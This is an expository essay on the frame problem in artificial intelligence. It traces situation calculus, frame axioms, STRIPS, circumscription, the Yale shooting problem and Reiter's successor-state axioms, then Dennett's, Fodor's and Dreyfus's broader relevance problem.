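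Harnad's demand is reasonable. Much of the appeal of thinking about minds as programs was that the same program could run on very different machines, so it is awkward to exclude a person who carries out the program by hand. Fodor proposed in 1991 that each symbol must directly cause the next, with no person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met. The rule isn't arbitrary, but Fodor would still have to explain why a person between two symbols stops the process from being a computation when a row of transistors doesn't.

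Hayes's loom is more useful against Searle's short argument from syntax. A list of rules on paper is purely formal and has no effects until someone or something carries it out, but a running computer is a physical machine whose states cause one another. Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody is not quite fair to Searle, since a recipe requires specific ingredients and a program can run on many different materials. Searle had stressed in 1980 that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer built from toilet paper and small stones. Those machines share a pattern of causes and effects, and he took it to be obvious that such a pattern has no meaning of its own.

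Hayes denied even that, writing that the symbols of machine code have quite definite meanings because each specifies a change in the state of the hardware. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly argued that what a program makes a machine do gives the program "a toehold in semantics". If they are right, Searle was wrong to say that a computer's symbols have no meaning except to its users. But these meanings concern only the inside of the machine, so they don't explain how the man in the room could know which Chinese word means "hamburger".

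## The frame problem as a problem in logic

Searle and his critics argued about whether symbols could mean anything to a machine. Eleven years before Searle's article, McCarthy and Hayes had found a difficulty that remains even if symbols can have meaning for a machine. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), they assumed that a programmer's sentences mean what she intends and asked what she would have to write for a machine to deduce the results of its actions.

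McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action will achieve its goal. They divided this task into an epistemological part, which is to represent the world so that the solution follows from the stated facts, and a heuristic part, which is to find the solution. Their paper dealt only with the epistemological part. The frame problem therefore began as a question about what someone has to write down, separate from how quickly a machine could use it.

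### Situations, actions and fluents

McCarthy and Hayes defined a *situation* as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a program has only some facts about it. A *fluent* is a property whose value can differ between situations, such as the color of a block or whether it is raining in a certain place.

McCarthy and Hayes wrote result(*p*, σ, *s*) for the situation that results when person *p* carries out action σ in situation *s*. Later authors shortened this to do(*a*, *s*) for action *a* in situation *s*. An axiom can connect the facts before an action with the facts after it. For example, if someone is standing at a safe with a key that fits it, the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key.

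In this notation, called the situation calculus, a fact about one situation implies nothing about the next unless an axiom connects them. This caused trouble when McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person could get into a conversation by looking up a number and dialing it. They assumed, among other things, that the caller had a telephone and that the other person was at home. The proof failed because nothing guaranteed that either fact would still hold after the caller looked up the number. They fixed it by adding to the axiom about phone books that the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home after the lookup, but they called these additions "quite ad hoc".

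### Painting an object and moving it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example. Object A is red and is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Two effect axioms describe what these actions do:

```
color(x, do(paint(x, c), s)) = c
position(x, do(move(x, p), s)) = p
```

Let S0 be the initial situation, S1 the situation after the painting, and S2 the situation after the move. The first axiom implies that A is blue in S1, and the second implies that A is in the garden in S2. The axioms don't imply that A is still blue in S2, though anyone would expect it to be. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every possible world that fits the axioms, and these two axioms fit a world in which moving an object turns it green. They also fit a world in which painting an object sends it to the roof, so they don't even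 determine where A is in S1.

Two frame axioms exclude such worlds:

```
color(x, s) = c     →  color(x, do(move(y, p), s)) = c
position(x, s) = p  →  position(x, do(paint(y, c), s)) = p
```

A was blue in S1. By the first frame axiom, moving something never changes a color, so A is still blue in S2. By the second axiom, A was still in the house in S1.

Two frame axioms are manageable, but the number needed grows with the number of actions multiplied by the number of properties. A program with 20 actions and 50 properties has 1,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, effect axioms cover 40 of the pairs, and the other 960 each need a frame axiom. If the program had twice as many actions and properties, and each action still changed two properties, it would need 3,920 frame axioms.

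Other authors count differently. McCarthy and Hayes multiplied the two numbers. In *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, Soutchanski (2025) doubles the product, to 2,000 here, because a true-or-false property may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. Even a property that an action sometimes changes can need a frame axiom for the cases where the action leaves it unchanged. In an example from Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2003), dropping one object doesn't break another, and doesn't break the dropped object either unless it is fragile.

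A computer can easily store 960 formulas, but someone has to think of them all, and if she forgets one, the program can't draw some conclusion that is obvious to people. A theorem prover also has to search through them. In the example, each new action that changes two properties would require another 48 frame axioms, almost all about things nobody would think worth mentioning.

### STRIPS

McCarthy and Hayes suggested describing an action only by what it changes and presuming that everything else stays the same. They compared this to a programming language, in which assigning a new value to one variable leaves the others alone. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) applied the same idea in a planning program for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. An earlier planner by Cordell Green, which did all its reasoning by logical proof, needed an axiom to establish that boxes stay where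 they are when the robot moves, and it might have to prove this again after every step.

STRIPS instead keeps a list of the facts that currently hold. Each action has a precondition, a *delete list* of facts that it may make false, and an *add list* of facts that it makes true. Moving A from the house to the garden looks like this:

```
move(A, House, Garden)
  precondition:  position(A, House)
  delete:        position(A, House)
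  add:           position(A, Garden)
```

To work out the result of an action, the program copies its list of facts, removes those on the delete list and adds those on the add list. If color(A, Blue) was on the old list, it is on the new one too, because nothing removed it. A program with twenty actions therefore needs twenty such descriptions and no frame axioms.

Nilsson and Fikes achieved this by handling the step from one situation to the next outside logic. A separate procedure updates the list of facts, and the theorem prover only answers questions about one list at a time. This was a sensible choice for a robot planner, but it didn't answer McCarthy and Hayes's question of how to express in logic that most things stay the same. The rule that facts not listed as changed stay true is part of the procedure, not a formula the program can reason with.

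The rule gives wrong answers when an action has side effects that its description leaves out. Nilsson and Fikes noticed this themselves. Suppose the program has deduced from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and has added this to its list. If the robot then pushes one box away, the delete list for pushing removes the box's old position, but the statement that the boxes are next to each other stays on the list of facts. To solve this, they chose certain basic properties, such as position, and stored with every derived fact the basic facts it depended on. When one of those basic facts was deleted, the program would no longer rely on the derived fact.

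This doesn't help when the side effect is a change in another basic fact. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, discusses packages that travel in trucks. If the description of driving mentions only the truck's position, then after a drive to the airport the program records that the truck is at the airport, that the package is in the truck, and that the package is still at the depot. The programmer can add the package to the description, but she has to foresee every such effect. Lin's harder example is a large C program, where changing one pointer (a stored memory address) may change the values of many others, and it is hard to work out which.

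STRIPS remained useful despite this. *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, by Abdulaziz and Lammich, gives a computer-checked account of the STRIPS fragment of PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The account includes Vladimir Lifschitz's theory of when STRIPS descriptions are sound. Researchers have also used PDDL to test language models on reasoning about actions.

### Default reasoning and circumscription

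Logicians wanted to express the STRIPS assumption as a formula stating that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this principle the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express this law because it is *monotonic*, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose the program concludes that moving A leaves it blue, and then receives the premise that the move put A into a pot of green paint. The program ought to withdraw its conclusion, but in classical logic the conclusion still follows from the enlarged set of premises.

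Around 1980 several researchers developed *non-monotonic* logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, then believe γ". *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) illustrates how such rules can conflict. By default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two consistent sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. If we accept only what both sets contain, we can conclude nothing about Nixon's pacifism, which seems right.

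McCarthy's own method was *circumscription*. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy formalized the jump to the conclusion that the only things with a certain property are those we can show to have it. He later applied this to the frame problem, in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986), by introducing a property of being *abnormal*. A single axiom replaces all the frame axioms:

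> If a fact holds in a situation, and it is not abnormal with respect to an event in that situation, then it still holds after the event.

The programmer also states the known exceptions, for example that a person's being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep. A *model* of the axioms is a way the world could be if they are true. Circumscription minimizes abnormality by considering only *minimal* models. A model is minimal if no other model omits some of its abnormalities without adding others. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

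This gives the right answer for painting and moving. The axioms require only two abnormalities, one in A's color when someone paints A and one in A's position when someone moves A. A's color is therefore normal with respect to the move, so A stays blue.

### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, tested the method on a very short story. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. Apart from McCarthy's general axiom, Hanks and McDermott needed only three:

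1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterward, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shooting.

The story should end with the person dead. Someone loads the gun, a gun normally stays loaded during a wait, and so it is still loaded when someone fires it. The only abnormality in this model is that the person stops being alive.

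Hanks and McDermott found a second model that also contains only one abnormality. In this model, the gun inexplicably becomes unloaded during the wait. The shot then has no effect, so the person stays alive without adding a second abnormality.

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Being alive, when someone shoots |
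| Unintended model | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | Being loaded, when someone waits |

Every model has at least one abnormality, because if the gun stayed loaded and the person stayed alive until the shot, axiom 3 would require one. Each of the two models has an abnormality that the other lacks, so both are minimal. Circumscription allows only conclusions that are true in both, so we can conclude only that the person is alive or dead at the end, which is useless.

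Each model results from applying the default in a different order. If we start from the beginning, we assume that the gun stays loaded and then have to accept that the shot changes something. If we start from the end, we can assume that the person survives the shot, so the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. People reason forward here because causes come before their effects, but circumscription compares sets of abnormalities without regard to when they occur. Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two solutions in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic. In a message about their work, archived in SAILDART (1986), McCarthy accepted that circumscription, combined with the then-current theories of abnormality, didn't always do what he wanted.

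Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and Lifschitz extended circumscription to express this preference. Both proposals imply that the person in the story dies. But later changes aren't always more likely. If someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the rule implies that it disappeared just before she came back. Hanks and McDermott noted a similar weakness. If years had passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded.

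They also had a more general complaint. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple addition to logic that would work for any subject. If researchers must first decide which answer is right and then devise an axiom that produces it, the axiom explains very little. This criticism is fair and applies well beyond the shooting example, but it doesn't show that a non-monotonic solution is impossible. Researchers later found versions that worked.

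### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs only classical logic. Andrew Haas had proposed a forerunner in 1987 that used axioms stating which actions could explain a change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives the example that if a robot was holding an object and in the next situation is not, then the robot put it down. This axiom has the same consequences as a series of frame axioms, because it implies that the robot keeps holding the object during any action other than putting it down.

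Soutchanski derives Reiter's axiom for color in three steps. The first is to rewrite the effect axiom so that it begins with a variable *a* standing for any action:

```
a = paint(x, c)  →  color(x, do(a, s)) = c
```

The second step is to assume that the programmer has listed everything that can change a color. Soutchanski calls this the *causal completeness assumption*. Painting is the only such action here, so if *x* had color *c* and no longer has it, someone must have painted *x* a different color:

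```
color(x, s) = c ∧ color(x, do(a, s)) ≠ c  →  ∃c′ (a = paint(x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c)
```

The third step is to combine the two into a single *successor-state axiom*:

```
color(x, do(a, s)) = c  ↔
    a = paint(x, c)  ∨  [color(x, s) = c ∧ ¬∃c′ (a = paint(x, c′) ∧ c′ ≠ c)]
```

In words, an object has a certain color after an action exactly when either the action painted it that color or it already had that color and the action didn't paint it a different one.

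When A is moved to the garden, the first alternative fails because the action was not painting A blue. The second holds because A was already blue and moving it isn't painting it some other color, so A is still blue. This inference also requires axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions. Otherwise, "move" and "paint" might name the same action.

The same method gives the expected ending to the Yale story. Suppose that only loading makes the gun loaded, and only unloading makes it stop being loaded. Then the gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading, or when the gun was loaded before and the action wasn't unloading. Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun is still loaded when someone fires it. By specifying which actions can unload the gun, the programmer has ruled out the unintended model, in which it becomes unloaded for no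 apparent reason.

The program with 50 properties now needs 50 successor-state axioms, one for each property, instead of 960 frame axioms. Reiter's scheme also has one precondition axiom for each of the 20 actions, which brings the total to 70. This total excludes the axioms about action names, which cover 190 pairs of different names, but a computer can generate those automatically. The successor-state axioms are also short. Brachman and Levesque point out that the length of each depends on how many actions affect its property, and in this example an average of less than one action affects each property.

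A program that uses successor-state axioms never has to withdraw a conclusion, because it doesn't guess. The programmer guesses instead, when she assumes that her list of causes is complete. If she later thinks of the pot of green paint, she can't just add an axiom that moving an object into the pot turns it green, because that would contradict the old axiom for color, which implies that moving an object never changes its color. She has to add the new effect to her list and derive the axiom for color again, which a program can do for her, though only she can decide that the list is complete.

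### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

Reiter's method starts from a complete list of effects, so it doesn't provide a way to find the indirect ones. Finding them is the *ramification problem*. In the example of the package in the truck, the programmer would like to state once that a package in a truck is wherever the truck is, and have the program work out that driving, towing or shipping the truck moves the package too.

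An ordinary logical statement of this constraint doesn't determine what happens to the package when the truck moves. Suppose the truck goes from the depot to the airport. The constraint holds if the package goes too, but it also holds if the package falls out and stays at the depot. Each outcome involves one change besides the truck's own, so preferring fewer changes doesn't determine which one occurs. Lin therefore writes the constraint as a causal rule: a package's being in a truck at a certain place *causes* the package to be at that place. Lin's system combines such rules with the direct effects of each action to produce complete successor-state axioms and STRIPS-like descriptions. It needs a finite list of all the objects of each type, and someone still has to write the causal rules.

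The *qualification problem* concerns the conditions under which an action works. McCarthy and Hayes first assumed that dialing a person's number leads to a conversation if that person is at home, then listed seven ways this could fail. For example, the page might be missing from the phone book, the caller might be blind, or the person at the other end might become incapacitated. Each exception could be added to the axiom as a further condition, but they could always think of more. McCarthy later used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires, among other things, oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other.

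A fixed set of actions and properties needs a large but definite number of frame axioms, whereas the conditions for a successful phone call have no such limit. Reiter's scheme gives each action a precise precondition and, as Soutchanski puts it, ignores the "minor" qualifications. That is reasonable in a factory where little goes wrong, but the program will sometimes treat an action as definitely possible when it isn't.

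Default reasoning seems better suited to this problem. McCarthy and Hayes had already sketched an operator meaning "normally" for it, though they warned that the idea might prove useless. A program could assume that the telephone works unless it has information to the contrary. According to lecture slides from York University, people do much the same, and they usually take into account what they know that is relevant to whether a plan will work. A program that knows a great deal would also have to notice which of its facts are relevant, a difficulty Dennett later illustrated with his robots.

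### What researchers have solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". This means that a programmer who has chosen which actions and properties to represent, and knows what the actions do, can write a compact theory from which all the obvious non-effects follow. York University's slides limit the claim to *deterministic* actions, which have only one possible outcome. This excludes tossing a coin, because an axiom stating that it lands heads or tails doesn't fit the form that Reiter's method requires. Soutchanski writes that Reiter solved the problem "sometimes", for simple actions that happen instantly, one at a time, and have no hidden indirect effects. Other researchers have since extended the methods to many of the excluded cases.

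Even within these limits, a short theory may be slow to use. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the *representational* frame problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from the *inferential* one of working out what holds after an action. To update its whole description of the world with successor-state axioms, the program with 50 properties has to apply all 50 axioms after every action. A plan of ten actions therefore takes 500 applications, although only 20 of them can produce a change. Thielscher's own axioms describe how an action changes the state as a whole, so the unchanged facts carry over together, much as they do in STRIPS.

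All these methods assume that an action leaves most things unchanged, and whether that is true depends on which properties the programmer has chosen. Jerry Fodor showed this by defining a particle as a *fridgeon* whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator on therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Fridgeons are easy to handle in logic, since one short axiom describes what the switch does to all of them. But if a programmer's vocabulary were full of such properties, most actions would no longer leave most things unchanged. Programmers leave fridgeons out because they already know which properties are worth tracking, and nothing in STRIPS, circumscription or Reiter's axioms supplies that knowledge. Programmers must also specify what each action does, by writing the add and delete lists, the known abnormalities or the effect axioms.

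McCarthy and Hayes considered imitating natural selection, by mutating programs in a demanding environment, as a way to build an intelligent machine without writing its knowledge by hand. They thought this might succeed, but preferred to work by understanding what intelligence is. They warned that a program "might get out of control" if it was intelligent in a way its designer didn't understand.

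## Dennett's frame problem of finding relevant knowledge in time

Reiter's axioms let a programmer state briefly what an action leaves unchanged, but they don't determine which of the many valid conclusions a machine should spend time drawing. In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett turned this into a problem about intelligence in general. The essay opens with a story about three robots and a bomb.

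### R1, R1D1 and R2D1

The first robot, R1, has to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, and R1 works out that an action called PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t) will get it out of the room. The plan succeeds, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but does not conclude that the bomb will come out with the battery. More facts about wagons would not help, because R1's designers built it to deduce only the intended effects of its actions.

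The designers' next robot, R1D1, also deduces the side effects of its actions. It forms the same plan and starts working through the consequences. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. R1D1's design has no rule for deducing the conclusion about the bomb before the one about the walls. R1D1 also could not have deduced every consequence, because any set of facts has infinitely many.

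R2D1 labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room while the bomb ticks. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and adding each one to a list of things to ignore. R2D1 has to deduce each implication before labeling it, so it does all of R1D1's work as well as the labeling.

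Some invented figures illustrate how little the second repair achieves. Suppose the bomb will go off in five minutes, and the robot considers 100,000 implications in random order, only one of which concerns the bomb. If R1D1 deduces 100 implications a second, it gets through 30,000 and has a 30% chance of reaching the one about the bomb. If labeling an implication takes as long as deducing it, R2D1 gets through only 15,000 and has a 15% chance.

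Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky's explanation of why adding axioms can't solve the problem. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new axioms never remove existing theorems. Axioms about relevance therefore leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add more theorems stating that the unwanted ones are irrelevant. Dennett concludes that a robot must ignore most of its knowledge without first examining it to decide whether it can be ignored.

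Dennett knew he was stretching McCarthy and Hayes's term. Hayes called the broader difficulty "the whole pudding", and Dennett argued that if solutions to the narrow problem only move the difficulty elsewhere, the name should refer to that difficulty. McCarthy, who had read a draft, disagreed. In his notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (McCarthy, 1985), he proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow version, which he thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved. For the general version he liked McDermott's name, the "prediction problem". That name suits R1, which failed to predict where the bomb would go, better than it suits R1D1, whose predictions were all correct.

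### The midnight snack

Dennett's other example is making himself a sandwich late at night. He thinks there is turkey and mayonnaise in the refrigerator and bread in the breadbox, so he goes and puts them together, and pours himself a beer. To do this he has to know that friction will keep the turkey between the slices while he carries the plate, that beer poured into the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with a hand that is holding the jar. (McCarthy agreed with nearly all of the essay but called the mayonnaise its most repugnant feature.)

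People don't notice that they know such things, and Dennett thought this was why philosophers had overlooked the problem. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume explained learning by links between ideas. On his account, a child who is spanked for reaching into the cookie jar comes to link reaching with spanking and spanking with pain, so she stops reaching. Dennett asked why the idea of pain should make her stop rather than recite a poem or stand on one foot. He wanted to know what mechanism gives an idea effects that fit its meaning, and saying that stopping is the sensible response doesn't explain that. A philosopher can leave the mechanism for somebody else to work out, but a programmer has to supply it because the computer starts with no knowledge at all.

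Dennett's *installation problem* is the problem of putting into an agent all the information it needs to plan in a changing world, in a form it can use. The semantic part of the problem is deciding what information to put in, and the syntactic part is choosing the format or mechanism that will hold it. Dennett reckons that people know trillions of things, for example that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. No brain could store each one as a separate sentence. It also couldn't deduce them all from a few axioms, because vast numbers of them have no logical connection with one another. The agent must therefore generate some of these facts quickly when it needs them.

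AI researchers hoped to skip the question of learning by installing an adult's knowledge directly, much as God is supposed to have made Adam fully grown. Dennett agreed that this was possible in principle but warned that it might be a dangerous shortcut.

Dennett called an agent that has knowledge but can't find it a "walking encyclopedia" that will walk over a cliff despite everything it contains about cliffs. McCarthy objected that an encyclopedia wouldn't walk anywhere, because knowledge does nothing without a mechanism that acts on it. Since 1958 he had wanted a program that infers from its stored sentences what it should do, and then does it. He admitted that nobody had built one. Existing programs worked because people had debugged their particular collections of facts, and adding another true fact could make them draw false conclusions.

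As a smaller step, McCarthy suggested a "Missouri program", presumably named after the "Show-Me State". It would only check arguments that a robot should do something, and a separate mechanism would supply the arguments. Such a program could confirm that Dennett's steps lead to a sandwich. It could also confirm that pulling the wagon brings out the bomb if it were given that argument, but R1 failed because nothing supplied it. McCarthy's proposal keeps the division that he and Hayes made in 1969 between stating the facts and searching them, and the wide frame problem lies almost entirely in the search, which he set aside.

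### The test of surprise

Dennett suggests that a snack-making robot should at least be surprised if the mayonnaise turns out to be concrete or the beer glass is glued to the shelf. To be surprised, it must have expected something else, and expecting the right thing takes a good deal of knowledge. Dennett would also have behaved differently if told that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile for spreading. The *Sphex* wasp, by contrast, keeps repeating its routine for checking its burrow until it collapses.

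A robot can detect some surprises, however, by comparing its hand's actual position with its planned position. It can discover the glued glass this way without storing any fact about glue. Dennett accepts that people often manage in a similar way. They plan sloppily, remember stories about fools who painted themselves into corners, and check their progress as they go. But checking begins only after the action has begun, which would have been too late for R1. Comparing positions also wouldn't reveal that the turkey is poisoned, since poison doesn't affect how the meat cuts. To respond to the warning, the robot has to connect something it was told earlier with the sandwich it is making now.

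### Why perfect probabilities would not be enough

The problem of induction also concerns good expectations about the future. It is the old question of what our past evidence entitles us to believe about cases we haven't observed. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is simply an instance of this problem, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly controversial.

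Dennett had already argued against it. Suppose someone solves the problem of induction and gives R1D1 the correct probability of every effect it could detect. R1D1 now believes that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that the door will open inward with probability 0.5, that the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. R1D1 needs the belief about the bomb, but its probability doesn't make it stand out, and the belief about elephants has a higher one.

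Weighting each probability by how much the outcome matters would put the bomb at the top of the list. If losing the battery counts as −100 and a noisy wheel as 0, the bomb contributes 0.997 × (−100) = −99.7. But R1D1 has to calculate the whole list to find out what is at the top. It can't do this once and keep the result, because the bomb's position on the wagon matters only when the robot is considering moving the wagon. Learning which facts tend to matter in which situations wouldn't help either if those lessons were just more entries in the same store. Dennett's argument therefore refutes the claim that the two problems are identical, but it leaves open whether learning could organize the store itself.

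Probability is also hard to apply to a puzzle that Dennett borrows from McCarthy. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the questioner excludes bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thought that such an artificial situation had no probability, which makes it hard to speak of the probability of a bridge given the cannibals.

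People solve the puzzle by assuming that other things are equal. Dennett pointed out that this phrase is useful precisely because nobody has to list the other things it covers, and anyone who could list them would not need it. He thought this style of reasoning was distinctively human. McCarthy, who tried to formalize it with circumscription, replied that it was no more distinctively human than logic.

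### Scripts and the designer's foresight

Schank's scripts, and the similar structures that Minsky called frames, let a program recognize a familiar kind of situation and limit what it considers accordingly. A program using the restaurant script doesn't spend time deducing irrelevant facts about the wallpaper. Dennett grants that this helps a program focus on relevant things and detect departures from the routine that its designer anticipated.

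Dennett objected that a script solves the frame problem in advance, and only for the cases its designer had in mind. When something else happens, the program often can't recover from its mistake and behaves like an insect trapped in a routine. The designer can add a provision for the new case, betting that such cases will come up again. Until she does, the program keeps making the same error. People rely on stereotypes too, but they formed them themselves and can draw on a deeper understanding when one fails. Dennett wrote that nobody had a workable idea of how experience could guide the machinery that writes a person's scripts.

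McCarthy thought this confused two kinds of help. A designer who improves a program must understand how it works, but someone who tells a robot a relevant fact needs to understand very little about the robot. The distinction is a good one, since a robot that could take advice would not have to wait for its designer. But the robot would still have to use the advice at the right moment. R1 already had the information that the bomb was on the wagon. Telling it again would not have helped, because R1 considered only the intended effects of its actions.

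### Cognitive wheels

Dennett's essay is called "Cognitive Wheels" because animals don't have wheels. Wheels work very well, but no mammal, bird or reptile has them, probably because it is hard to get blood and nerves across the gap between a wheel and its axle. A *cognitive wheel* is a proposal about how thinking works that is just as unbiological, however elegant it may be as engineering.

Dennett suspected that every existing proposal for the frame problem was a cognitive wheel, his term for an unbiological design in a theory of cognition. He found it hard to imagine that the detailed procedures of circumscription had any counterpart in the brain. Without one, he argued, the proposal amounts to the observation that people jump to conclusions, which everyone already knew. He did not think unbiological parts were always a fault, however. A model whose lowest levels resemble nothing in the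 brain may still match human thinking at a higher level, and McCarthy's formal work might clarify what any mechanism of common sense, biological or not, has to achieve.

This complaint differs from the one about the robots. If a machine using circumscription had rescued the battery, it would have solved its own frame problem, whether or not people solve theirs the same way. Dennett admitted that the warning "beware of cognitive wheels" has about as much content as a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high.

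### Fodor's claim that anything may be relevant

Jerry Fodor broadened the problem further. In *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, Dietrich and Fields (1995) describe his view that the mind has *modules*, such as those for vision and hearing, which work quickly because each uses only its own small database. A central system decides what to believe and can draw on everything the person knows. Fodor modeled this system on science, where evidence for a hypothesis may come from any field. As he put it, "our botany constrains our astronomy". How well one belief is supported may also depend on all the others taken together.

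If he is right, a robot can never permanently rule out any part of its memory as irrelevant. Even the color of the walls would matter to R1D1 if its memory also included the fact that bombs in yellow rooms explode when someone moves them. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Hayes replied that Fodor misunderstood the frame problem and didn't know it "from a bunch of bananas".

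The Stanford Encyclopedia separates two questions that Fodor's discussion tends to combine. The first is how a process can keep to a manageable amount of information. The second is how it gets the *right* information, given that what is relevant changes with the task. For example, when a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant effect is that the shelf underneath is now exposed.

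Dietrich and Fields reply that Fodor's standard is impossible to meet. Fodor holds that a rational believer considers a non-arbitrary sample of all the relevant evidence, but often nobody can know what is relevant until afterward. If people could always know in advance, Dietrich and Fields wrote in 1995, researchers would already know which information bears on curing AIDS. Dietrich and Fields conclude that no computer or other physical system, including a person, could be rational in this sense. The brain therefore doesn't achieve perfect relevance, so nobody needs to explain how it could. But their argument doesn't explain how people so often do well enough, which is all that R1's designers wanted.

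Fodor later gave a different argument in a book published in 2000, which *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) analyzes. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. The thought's effect depends on the plan, whereas a symbol has the same syntax wherever it occurs. Fodor inferred that thinking must involve more than a process that responds only to syntax.

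Ludwig and Schneider argue that Fodor's own definitions make one of his premises false. A symbol with a fixed shape can make a varying contribution because the rules respond to combinations of symbols. In a program that reasons about a kettle, for example, the line (HOT STOVE) leads to a new conclusion if (ON KETTLE STOVE) is also in the store, and to none if it isn't. Ludwig and Schneider rightly treat this as separate from the relevance problem, since a program may respond correctly to two facts once it has them together and still have no way of picking those two out of a million.

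### Letting sleeping dogs lie

McDermott thought that AI did not have the frame problem, and most AI programs use a version of what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. Like STRIPS, these programs change only the facts that an action is known to affect and leave the rest unchanged. This saves time because the length of an update depends on how many facts the action changes, not on how many the robot has stored.

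But the program misses any side effect that nobody listed, such as a package moving with its truck. R1 made the same mistake when it failed to infer that the bomb would move with the wagon. The strategy reduces how much the program has to compute, but someone must decide beforehand what is relevant by listing what each action affects.

Fodor showed that the strategy of ignoring what hasn't changed also needs a vocabulary without concepts like his fridgeons, because flipping the refrigerator switch would change a fact about every particle in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares fridgeons with Nelson Goodman's invented color *grue*, which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally. Goodman used this example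 to show that induction needs the right predicates.

### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a robot given rules for deciding what is relevant in each context would also need a way to recognize the context. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) quotes his example of a program analyzing a picture, in which recognizing each context depends on recognizing a larger one. To identify two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must have distinguished features such as hair from shadows and highlights, and those features are relevant only in a broader setting, such as a home, where faces are expected. The program must recognize that setting by the setting's own relevant features, as a social scene rather than a weather scene, and so pick out the people rather than the clouds.

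Wheeler finds the same regress in the proposal that a program should use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to limit its search. The program needs a way to choose the heuristic that suits the situation, and if it uses a second heuristic to choose, it needs a way to choose that one. He also cites a dilemma from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. If a system retrieves an item before judging its relevance, it has the same problem as R2D1, but it is hard to see how it could judge an item it hasn't retrieved.

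The regress depends on the assumption that a program can recognize a context only by features it has already selected as relevant. A designer can end the regress by letting a fixed cue trigger a response directly, for example by making any ticking sound call up what the robot knows about bombs. The robot will sometimes mistake a clock for a bomb, but people make similar mistakes. This reply to Dreyfus leaves open where the cues come from. In a hand-designed system, a person chose them, and they work only in the situations she considered. According to Wheeler, AI researchers avoided this difficulty by working in small artificial worlds where they could list every context in advance.

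### Limited minds and good enough answers

People forget things, overlook consequences and act on incomplete information. In Herbert Simon's theory of *bounded rationality*, this is normal for an agent with limited time and memory. Such an agent deals with Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking by stopping once it finds an answer that is good enough.

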